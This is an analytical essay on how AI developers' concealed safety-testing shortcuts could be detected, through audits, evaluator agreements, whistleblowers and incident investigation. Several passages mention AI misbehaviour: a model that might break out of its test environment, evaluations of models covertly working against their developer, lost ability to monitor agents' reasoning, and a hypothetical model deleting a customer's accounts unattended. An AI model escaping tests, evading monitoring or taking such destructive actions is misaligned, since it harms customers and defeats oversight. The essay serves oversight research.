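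The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each treated plant and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff repeated the measurements at a random selection of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with these repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot). Repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully at plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come from using better auditors.

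The treated plants then cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. That is modest compared with the differences between plants, and most of the cut came from the worst polluters. The treated plants got the random assignment, central pay and repeat checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

#### Would it work for AI developers?

Paying auditors from a central fund should carry over easily to AI. If a moderate audit costs about $1m and there are six developers, an annual levy of $2m on each would pay for an audit of every developer and a full repeat of each audit by a second team.

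Nobody can rerun Ardley's testing period the way a technician can measure the same chimney again a few weeks later, but a second auditor can check the first by drawing her own sample from the same stored logs. If she finds missing tests where the first auditor reported none, the regulator has evidence about both Ardley's testing and the first auditor's reliability. This is another reason to require developers to keep the logs.

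Random assignment probably loses the most in such a small market. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, so an auditor who annoyed one of them could easily do without its goodwill. If there are four qualified AI auditors and a yearly draw, each returns to Ardley every four years on average. Ardley can't refuse an auditor, but it can answer her questions slowly. The draw might also assign a specialist in the internal workings of models to a job that is mostly reading calendars and interviewing managers. And every auditor would eventually see every developer's secrets. AI companies already worry that evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals, according to a Reuters report on CNA's website.

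Gujarat's plants also had a numerical limit to meet and a regulator who could punish them for exceeding it. An honest report about an AI developer would have less effect if the developer had promised only to test "extensively", or if the report reached nobody with the power to act on it.

### Paying auditors for each developer they catch

One alternative is to pay auditors a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) warn in *Both eyes open* that this can leave the market without any good auditors.

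The model extends the race model by Han and colleagues described earlier. A government makes every AI company use an auditor but can't tell good auditors from bad ones. Each auditor first decides whether to pay for good tools and staff. Good auditors catch unsafe companies with some probability, and bad ones never do. Each company sees which kind of auditor it has before deciding whether to develop safely. A company that gets caught has to slow down to a fraction of the safe speed.

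Suppose, using invented figures, that good tools and staff leave an auditor $1m out of pocket, a bad auditor breaks even, and the bounty for catching an unsafe company is $5m. Good auditors catch 60% of unsafe companies. If companies cut corners whatever auditor they have, a good auditor earns 0.6 × $5m − $1m = $2m on average, so investing in quality pays. But if companies behave well whenever they see a good auditor, she never catches anyone and loses $1m. A larger bounty won't help, because she never collects it. So bounties reward investment in quality only if companies keep cutting corners when they see a good auditor, which means good auditors aren't deterring them.

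Bova and colleagues recommend paying every auditor unless the government finds evidence that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. Suppose this payment is $3m. The good auditor's client behaves, so she keeps the payment and earns $2m after subtracting the $1m extra cost of being good. The bad auditor's client cuts corners, so he keeps the $3m only if the government doesn't find out. If the government finds out half the time, he earns $1.5m on average and would do better to invest in quality. In general, the payment multiplied by the chance of finding out has to exceed the extra cost of being good. If that chance is one in three, the same as Ardley's chance of exposure at the starting figures, $3m is the break-even payment.

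The scheme therefore needs someone other than the auditor to discover missed shortcuts, at least sometimes. Repeat checks like those in Gujarat could do this. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme requires a government with a strong capacity to monitor the market.

The bounty scheme works only if good auditors catch enough unsafe companies to change how companies behave, and it slows companies down needlessly if the technology carries little risk. In the simulations, reducing the number of auditors from 50 to 10 made no difference, but reducing the number of AI companies from 50 to 10 weakened the benefit, which matters because there are fewer than ten leading developers. Auditors in the model also never accuse a safe company, but a real bounty would give them a reason to.

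### Finding something and being allowed to publish it

An auditor with perfect incentives may still be unable to tell anyone what she found. Suppose yearly audits find Ardley's shortcut 60% of the time, but the auditors can publish only half of these findings. The audits then add 0.3 to the detection rate instead of 0.6. The expected sanction is about $421m, so hiding the shortcut is profitable again.

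Developers usually have some control over publication. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each participating company, and the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. In the review of OpenAI's monitoring described earlier, METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary.

In a more recent case, METR used internal data and staff interviews from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to examine how fast Anthropic was improving its models. On 5 November it published its estimate that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, so the public has to trust METR's judgement more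 than it would like.

METR could still publish an unwelcome finding. It compared the risk report that Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL). The data are hard to interpret, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic took a shortcut or meant to mislead anyone. But nobody without access to the private data could have made the comparison.

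Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR is worried about. That concern is reasonable, but a developer that wanted to hide something would say the same, and a reader of the redacted report can't tell whether that is happening.

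Redacting the evidence matters less to readers who trust the auditor than to those who have to prove a claim. If an auditor published the sentence "Ardley tested for four weeks" with the logs blacked out, many customers would believe her, but a plaintiff would still need the logs.

Letting AI auditors give a regulator their full evidence in confidence would avoid some of this conflict. Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator, which could act on their readings without publishing them. An AI regulator could likewise penalize a developer without revealing its trade secrets. Customers would learn less, though, so this would strengthen legal penalties more than market ones.

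### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI had let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*, but the assessments under the new agreements focus on models during training and internal use.

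The main terms of OpenAI's agreement with the assessors appear in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, in Mother Jones' report and in the announcement passages that AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information from what the assessors publish.

| Assessor | What it examines | Staff it can talk to | What it publishes |
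|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | Two reports, including the questions it couldn't assess |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), including what OpenAI's own tests missed; probably also a second review of its monitoring | Unclear | Its findings |
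| Transluce | What is missing from OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Its findings |
| Goodfire | The inside of models during training, to find and fix unwanted behaviour | Unclear | Some findings as the work proceeds; its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's task comes closest to looking for a shortcut, because it concerns OpenAI's testing, but the task is to find how the tests could be better, not to check whether OpenAI ran all the tests it had promised. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the one training run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5bn and that Goodfire turned it down, which could count for or against Goodfire's independence.

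Apollo's terms are the best documented. Its access extends only to agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch article. OpenAI can redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain publicly how the redactions affect its conclusions. Its only protection against OpenAI steering it towards carefully chosen staff is that it can describe the arrangement.

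#### What employees say

Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an assessor at Ardley worked under this rule and a tester told her that management had dropped the long trials. She could ask for the logs and publish the gap if she found it there. If the logs were outside her agreed scope, she would have to ask Ardley to confirm the story. Ardley could admit the shortcut or refuse to confirm it. If it refused, her readers would learn that it had declined to attest to something, but not what.

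Some rule like this is reasonable, because employees can misunderstand a decision or repeat a rumour, and an unconfirmed accusation could hurt a careful developer. But when the assessor asks for an attestation, Ardley learns that somebody has talked. If it approved only eight employees for interviews, and two of them knew about the trials, it could quickly work out who. The rule would be safer for employees if the assessor could first search the records on her own, without explaining why.

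#### The critics and OpenAI's reply

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Critics mainly object that four narrow projects don't provide it. Boise State Public Radio reports that Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI dismissed, calls the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to walk back quietly. He argues that embedded auditing can't achieve its aims if OpenAI hires auditors to do a specific job. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October.

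Apollo seems to agree with some of this. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports Apollo's view that assessors need the same access as employees to be truly independent, including the logs and documents they would need if the developer tried to hide something unfavourable. Apollo regards the pilot as a first step.

OpenAI points to the lack of standards and defends the access it gives assessors. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, says they get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also says assessors can get statements from it about things they learn informally.

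Both sides may be right, because they are judging the access by different standards. Access to intermediate models and training records is deep, and most earlier evaluators had much less. But the critics are right that it falls short of what employees have. An employee who hears something odd can look into it the same day, even if it has nothing to do with her project, while an assessor with an agreed list of claims has to ask permission first. A concealed shortcut is unlikely to be on that list. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, which OpenAI signed voluntarily, but concludes that they don't meet Altman's commitment.

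### What Anthropic has done since its pledge

Anthropic made its pledge first, promising evaluators in September access "comparable to an employee's". ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the company wanted evaluators to verify, among other things, that a developer is keeping its safety commitments, which is almost the same as looking for shortcuts.

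Accenture, the consulting firm Anthropic chose as its first evaluator, is a strange fit for the job. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will fund the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Faculty, the Accenture AI business that will lead the evaluation, may do excellent technical work, but a damaging report could cost Accenture far more than the evaluation contract.

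Anthropic's October agreement with METR is stronger. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, excluding customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing what they cover. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. OpenAI, by contrast, has a procedure that is triggered when an unapproved employee approaches Apollo.

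Few evaluators get these terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Days before the METR agreement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations.

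McCandlish says the work for METR's November report began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it, so the report does not test the new terms. It does suggest where the first dispute may arise, because Anthropic removed evidence about what was driving its speed-up, and it is unclear whether the narrower categories would still allow that. Legal privilege may matter more for shortcuts. If Ardley's lawyers had attended the meeting that cut the testing, Ardley might claim the minutes were privileged and withhold them from an evaluator.

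### Do developers act on the findings?

Publishing a finding doesn't guarantee that the developer will respond. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published two days after OpenAI signed its agreements, tries to measure how often developers do. Its researchers collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about leading models. The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and described what might be a safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks.

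Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company described a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

That definition is demanding, so the 86% is not the share of findings that developers ignored. A company may fix a problem without crediting whoever found it, or may want to avoid explaining the weakness to attackers. But an evaluator or customer can't rely on a repair that nobody has documented, or one that no outsider has verified, such as OpenAI's patches to its monitoring system.

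The figures for governments are clearer. The researchers documented some policy use of 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action. Most of these findings probably concern defects, which a developer can repair, while a shortcut calls for a penalty. Still, if findings rarely lead to binding action, audits can raise the detection rate and yet leave customers to impose most of the penalty.

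A dispute in November illustrates the difficulty. A few days after METR's estimate, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and decided that the model had not reached one of its thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz argues that METR's report makes this decision untenable. He acknowledges a gap in his case, because the estimate refers to a newer internal model, but he considers the two models reasonably close. Whether or not he is right, METR could publish its estimate, but Anthropic decided how to interpret its own threshold.

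The Belfer researchers recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, modelled on those used in sectors such as drugs, transport and finance. In a simple version, the developer would have 60 days to answer each serious finding in writing, and the auditor would then check the answer.

### The new audit rules

State lawmakers have started to pass laws on outside audits, while the federal government has relied on a voluntary promise, the White House Accord. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on some of the bills, describes the state laws, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the accord.

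| | Illinois: SB 315 | California: SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Requires leading developers to have an independent audit every year | Sets up a process for writing audit standards, and a state register of AI auditors | Records six companies' promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator |
| Who selects the auditor | Not given in the coalition's account | Not given, but only registered auditors may offer or conduct AI audits | In practice, the company |
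| What becomes public | Audit results, under publication rules in the law | The coalition mentions no duty to publish audits | NPR mentions no duty to publish |
| When duties begin | Not given in the coalition's account | Standards await working groups; no date given | Signed in September 2026; no legal duty |

Illinois's law is the only one in the table that actually requires audits. It also has rules on auditors' access and on keeping records, which could help with deleted logs. How much the law deters shortcuts will depend heavily on who chooses the auditor. With the four invented auditors above, hiding a shortcut would still be profitable if Ardley chose the auditor, but would only break even if the auditor were drawn at random. Anyone relying on SB 315 should check the statute for how the auditor is chosen and when the first audit is due.

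California's two measures regulate auditors more than developers. SB 813 asks the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures, and AB 1405 bars unregistered people and companies from auditing. A register could provide a penalty that dishonest auditors otherwise escape. If the state could remove an auditor from the register after a repeat check exposed a missed shortcut, the auditor would lose all its Californian clients instead of one contract. For a large auditor, that loss would easily exceed the $6m in the earlier example. However, slow or costly registration would reduce the already small supply of auditors and might deter nonprofits that audit for free.

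The Accord leaves the most to the companies' discretion. OpenAI presents its four agreements as supporting its commitments under the Accord. This is plausible because the promise is so general, and OpenAI might also have kept it by giving the same four assessors half as much access.

The Transparency Coalition doesn't describe any of the state laws as including random assignment or a central pool. Virginia may have the best opportunity to add them. It has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for AI auditors, and its legislators could consider a bill in early 2027.

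## What employees and reporters bring out

Ardley's testers know that ten weeks of testing became four because they did the testing, so they don't have to sample logs or negotiate access to find out. A tester who sat in the meeting knows about the decision even if the model turns out to be sound, whereas an outsider who starts from a defect has to work backwards to a possible cause. Employees can therefore expose a shortcut that never causes an incident, and they can do it while the logs still exist.

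### From knowing to proving

Several things have to go right before an employee's knowledge becomes evidence that an outsider can use:

1. She has to recognise the shortcut. A tester who has never read Ardley's safety framework may think four weeks is normal.
2. She needs a record, such as the original schedule or a message about the cut. Copying it may break her confidentiality agreement and give Ardley a reason to dismiss her.
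3. She has to decide to speak, which may cost her a salary, shares and a career in a field with few employers.
4. She has to reach somebody who can act. Her manager may be the person who cut the testing.
5. That person has to confirm the story. A careful reporter will look for a second source and ask Ardley for comment, which also warns Ardley.

If each step succeeds 80% of the time, only about a third of the cases get through all five.

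A concealed shortcut is more likely to come out if many employees know about it. If twenty know and each has a 3% chance per year of speaking out, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 46%. If only five know, it is 14%. These figures assume that employees decide independently, which is optimistic because a single dismissal can frighten all of them.

Reporters can combine accounts from people who each know only part of what happened, and they can publish a story about conduct that broke no law. But they can't force Ardley to hand over its logs. A story based on unnamed sources may convince customers and still prove nothing in court, unless it leads a regulator to demand the records.

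### Who uncovers corporate fraud

The closest large body of evidence comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004 to find out who exposed each one. Employees accounted for 17% of detections, the media for 13%, auditors for 10%, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, for 7%, and other regulators for 13%. Much of the rest came from people who study or trade shares, such as analysts and short sellers (who profit when a share price falls).

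Money seems to be a strong motive for employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, an American who knows of fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing responsibilities after speaking out.

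These are all frauds that somebody caught. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), by the same three economists, uses the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how many nobody catches. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look hard at the old accounts, and investors and reporters were suspicious as well. If the former clients were as likely to commit fraud as other companies, any extra fraud exposed among them reflects the extra scrutiny. For example, if investigators exposed fraud at 3% of the former clients but only 1% of other companies, normal scrutiny finds at most a third of frauds. The share is even lower if investigators missed some of the former clients' frauds.

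The actual estimate is also about one third. It implies that around 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in any year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%.

#### What this suggests for the detection rate

In the earlier formula, the share of shortcuts that ever come out is λ/(λ + μ). A share of one third fits Ardley's starting rates of 0.5 and 1, but it also fits slower rates of 0.1 and 0.2. The difference in speed matters little to Ardley, because the slower rates only lower the expected sanction from $313m to $250m. With that share, the expected sanction can't exceed a third of the full sanction, however fast both rates are. So if AI shortcuts come out about as often as these frauds, a sanction has to be more than three times the gain to deter them.

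The share may well be lower for AI developers. A company that invents revenue eventually has to explain where the cash is, whereas skipping a safety test leaves no discrepancy in the accounts. Analysts and short sellers study those accounts for a living, but they have no comparable data on safety testing.

On the other hand, AI staff are unusually outspoken. Korbak, Wang and Balesni mention in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for slower AI development. Signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than revealing a secret, but the signatures suggest that many employees care about more than money.

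If the other channels are weak, Ardley's risk depends heavily on its staff. Suppose its detection rate is 0.5, of which staff contribute 0.3. If fear halves their contribution, the expected sanction falls from $313m to $241m. If better protection doubles it, the expected sanction rises to $421m. Ardley would break even on the shortcut only if their contribution tripled.

### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

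Developers can lower this rate by paying people not to talk. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount that when the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, risking nearly $2m in equity he had already earned.

The news site Vox exposed these agreements in May 2024. They also barred people from mentioning that the agreements existed, so a former employee who had signed couldn't explain her silence. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's equity. Vox then published company documents, one with his signature, that gave OpenAI broad powers to take the equity back. OpenAI told former staff that it would not use those powers and released most of them from the agreements. Word of the terms had been spreading among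 departing staff for some time, but OpenAI did not change them until a reporter published the documents, and then did so within days.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements still blocked them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared weren't illegal. In July, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. OpenAI later published its policy for employees who want to raise concerns. A year later, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still described AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as a deterrent to whistleblowers.

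### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

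The dismissals followed a leak. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI's security staff then asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set chats on the messaging app Signal to delete themselves. Balesni says the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help analyse the attack, of passing information to The Information. Greenblatt denies this.

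#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI's first statement, in The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, accused the three of mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures. The company later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), its research leaders alleged a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns.

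OpenAI has not said publicly what information was involved. The Journal's unnamed sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, but OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when Forlini asked about them.

#### The researchers' account

Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports the different reasons the three say they were given. Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which it was his job to do. Balesni says the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked its intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI told her it was because she had accessed an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it, and she says that when she opened a sensitive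 email by mistake, she reported it within minutes.

The three AI safety researchers OpenAI fired deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak believes the real reason for his firing was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

OpenAI has replied to some of this. It told the Journal that staff were not authorised to use Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's email access itself, which leaves it unclear what it did object to.

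#### What is established

The public record shows that OpenAI dismissed the three, what their roles were, and that some of them used disappearing messages, but not whether they mishandled anything, who spoke to The Information, or whether their warnings contributed to the dismissals. OpenAI's silence doesn't settle these questions. Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons not to admit it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, is sceptical of the company but accepts that it might have good reasons that legal, ethical or other constraints make hard to share.

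Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, and they do protect secrets if somebody steals a phone. But they delete the record that could have shown the chats were innocent.

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for alleged leaking. He says he had sent board members a memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient". He also says the supposed leak was a brainstorming document that he had checked for sensitive material, according to Hindustan Times' *Ex-OpenAI employee on why he was fired*. OpenAI said it disagreed with many of his claims about its work.

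None of the three researchers publicly accused OpenAI of a concealed shortcut. The case matters here mostly because of how it affects colleagues who might know of one. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worries that staff will be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on". These reports come from one side of the dispute, but the fear is plausible even if OpenAI had good grounds for the firings. Employees who don't know which conversation got three colleagues fired may avoid permitted ones as well.

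In their letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. OpenAI kept working with METR, which was one of the four assessors it signed up in November. However, Apollo's agreement restricts what assessors can publish from conversations with staff.

### What the law protects

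A tester who wants to report Ardley's cut has different protection depending on where she works and whom she tells. These are the main rules:

| | What staff may report | To whom | Does it cover a lawful but dangerous shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | Only if the danger is catastrophic (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn in damage) |
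| EU, Whistleblower Directive and AI Act | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer, the authorities and, under certain conditions, the public | Usually not, unless it defeats the purpose of the rules |
| US federal law in force | Particular offences, such as securities fraud or false claims for government money | Depends on the statute | Generally not |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | AI security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, and failures to respond properly to a danger | Congress, the Justice Department, or a manager, among others | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |

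SB 53 protects reports that a developer has broken the statute itself, as well as disclosures about catastrophic risks. Sayidali and colleagues describe it as protecting only the latter, but the protection for reporting violations is more useful for exposing shortcuts. A large developer has to follow its published framework, so Ardley's tester could report that ten weeks became four without claiming that anyone was in danger. Ardley couldn't use a contract to forbid that report, and it would have to offer an anonymous internal channel.

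This protection covers only staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An accountant who noticed four weeks of computer use instead of ten would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected legal violations.

Suppose Ardley had made its promise in a blog post instead of its framework, and breaking it was lawful. To be protected, the tester would need reasonable cause to believe that the model posed a catastrophic danger. She knows which tests Ardley skipped, but not what they would have shown. The federal bill sets a lower bar for harm, but she would still have to point to a specific danger. A law that protected reports of any broken public safety promise would work better for concealed shortcuts.

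Current federal law has a larger gap. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who warned the government that a model might break out of its test environment, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face attack. It is unclear whether federal law would protect that employee. The bill to fix this was still pending in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026) says it would let employees who face retaliation win back their jobs and collect double back pay. In June, its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that a senior senator expects Congress to settle that bill together with military spending, but doesn't mention the amendment.

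The bill offers no reward for reporting. The Legal 500 notes that the False Claims Act might still provide one in some cases. If Ardley had sold its model to a government agency by falsely claiming ten weeks of testing, its tester might be able to sue and keep part of the money recovered, as health-care employees do.

The EU's protections have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They cover employees, former staff and contractors. They can also protect someone who goes to a reporter, for example if the authorities have not acted within the time limit, normally three months, or if the public is in imminent danger. The American rules in the table offer no comparable protection for talking to the press.

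SB 53 doesn't list outside auditors such as METR among the people staff may report to. So it probably wouldn't protect Korbak for what he told METR, although it could protect him for raising concerns with his managers if those concerns met the law's conditions.

Legal protections for employees also have to work when the reason for a dismissal is disputed. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male employee and denied any link to her objections. She denies the accusation, and outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53 partly addresses such disputes by shifting the burden of proof. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would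 have dismissed her anyway. The EU's rules also shift the burden to the employer.

### Trade secrets and false accusations

Developers can reasonably object that such laws put their secrets at risk. The design of a new model may be worth billions to a rival, and Anthropic gives METR unusually wide access but still withholds its model architectures. But somebody reporting Ardley's cut needs only a calendar and a test log, neither of which would help a rival build a better model. American law already lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. The objection is stronger when staff go to the press, because a reporter may publish a secret without recognising its commercial value.

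Protection may also encourage false or mistaken claims. A junior tester might report that the long trials were dropped, not knowing that another team had taken them over. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work might file a report first to make himself harder to dismiss. The laws protect people who make honest mistakes if their belief was reasonable, and EU countries must penalise people who knowingly make false reports or public disclosures.

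If mistaken reports led to full sanctions against a careful Ardley at a rate of 0.05 a year, the break-even detection rate would rise from 1.1 to about 1.3. But a report normally starts an investigation, which gives a careful developer time to produce its logs. The fraud research is also fairly reassuring. Dyck, Morse and Zingales concluded that financial rewards for whistleblowers seemed to work without the side effects critics often attribute to them. Protection from dismissal also gives people much less reason to invent a claim than a share of a large settlement does.

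## Tracing an incident back to a shortcut

An incident can draw attention to a shortcut even if no employee talks about it. Suppose Ardley's model has been on sale for fourteen months when it works unattended on a customer's accounts over a weekend and deletes half of them. Ardley had dropped the long trials, which covered this kind of work. Even someone who knows that can't be sure the missing trials are to blame, because the trials might not have caught the problem. The customer doesn't yet know that Ardley dropped them.

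### The procedure

An investigator can take the case in four steps:

1. Preserve the evidence. She asks Ardley in writing to keep the model, its logs, the test records and the staff's messages, and to stop any routine deletion. The customer saves its own logs too, because Ardley has no control over those.
2. Fix three dates: when the incident happened, when Ardley first knew of it, and when Ardley first told an outsider. A server log might give the first date, an internal alert the second and an email the third.
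3. Find out which safeguards Ardley had promised before the incident, and whether they were in place on the day.
4. Ask whether a careful developer, one that had done all the promised work, would have had the same incident.

The last step, judging whether the dropped trials would have revealed the problem, is the hardest because those trials were never run. At Ardley, the investigator can run them now on the stored model. Suppose the original plan called for 30 trials. If the model deletes records in 20% of trials, 30 would almost certainly have revealed the problem. If it deletes records in only 2%, the chance of revealing it would have been about 45%, and Ardley might well have released the same model even after running them all. The people who score the trials should follow the original instructions and not know what went wrong. Otherwise they will look for deleted records much harder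 than anyone would have at the time.

If she can't rerun anything, she can compare Ardley with other developers. Suppose one developer in five takes a shortcut like this, and 30% of those developers have such an incident within a year, compared with 10% of careful developers. An incident then raises the chance that the developer took the shortcut from 20% to 43%. If 25% of careful developers have such incidents, the chance rises only to 23%. Either figure would be a good reason to ask for the records, but not enough to justify a penalty.

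METR wants developers to do part of this routinely. It has asked AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR mainly wants to know what motives drove the model's behaviour and how training produced them. An investigator looking for a shortcut would also have to ask what staff decided and why.

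### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in 1975 using a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who didn't know the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34%, while readers who were told that the British had won said the chance had been about 57%.

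In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski found a similar effect on judgments of blame. They asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said yes. They told others that the city had declined to pay and a flood had followed, and 57% of that group judged the city negligent.

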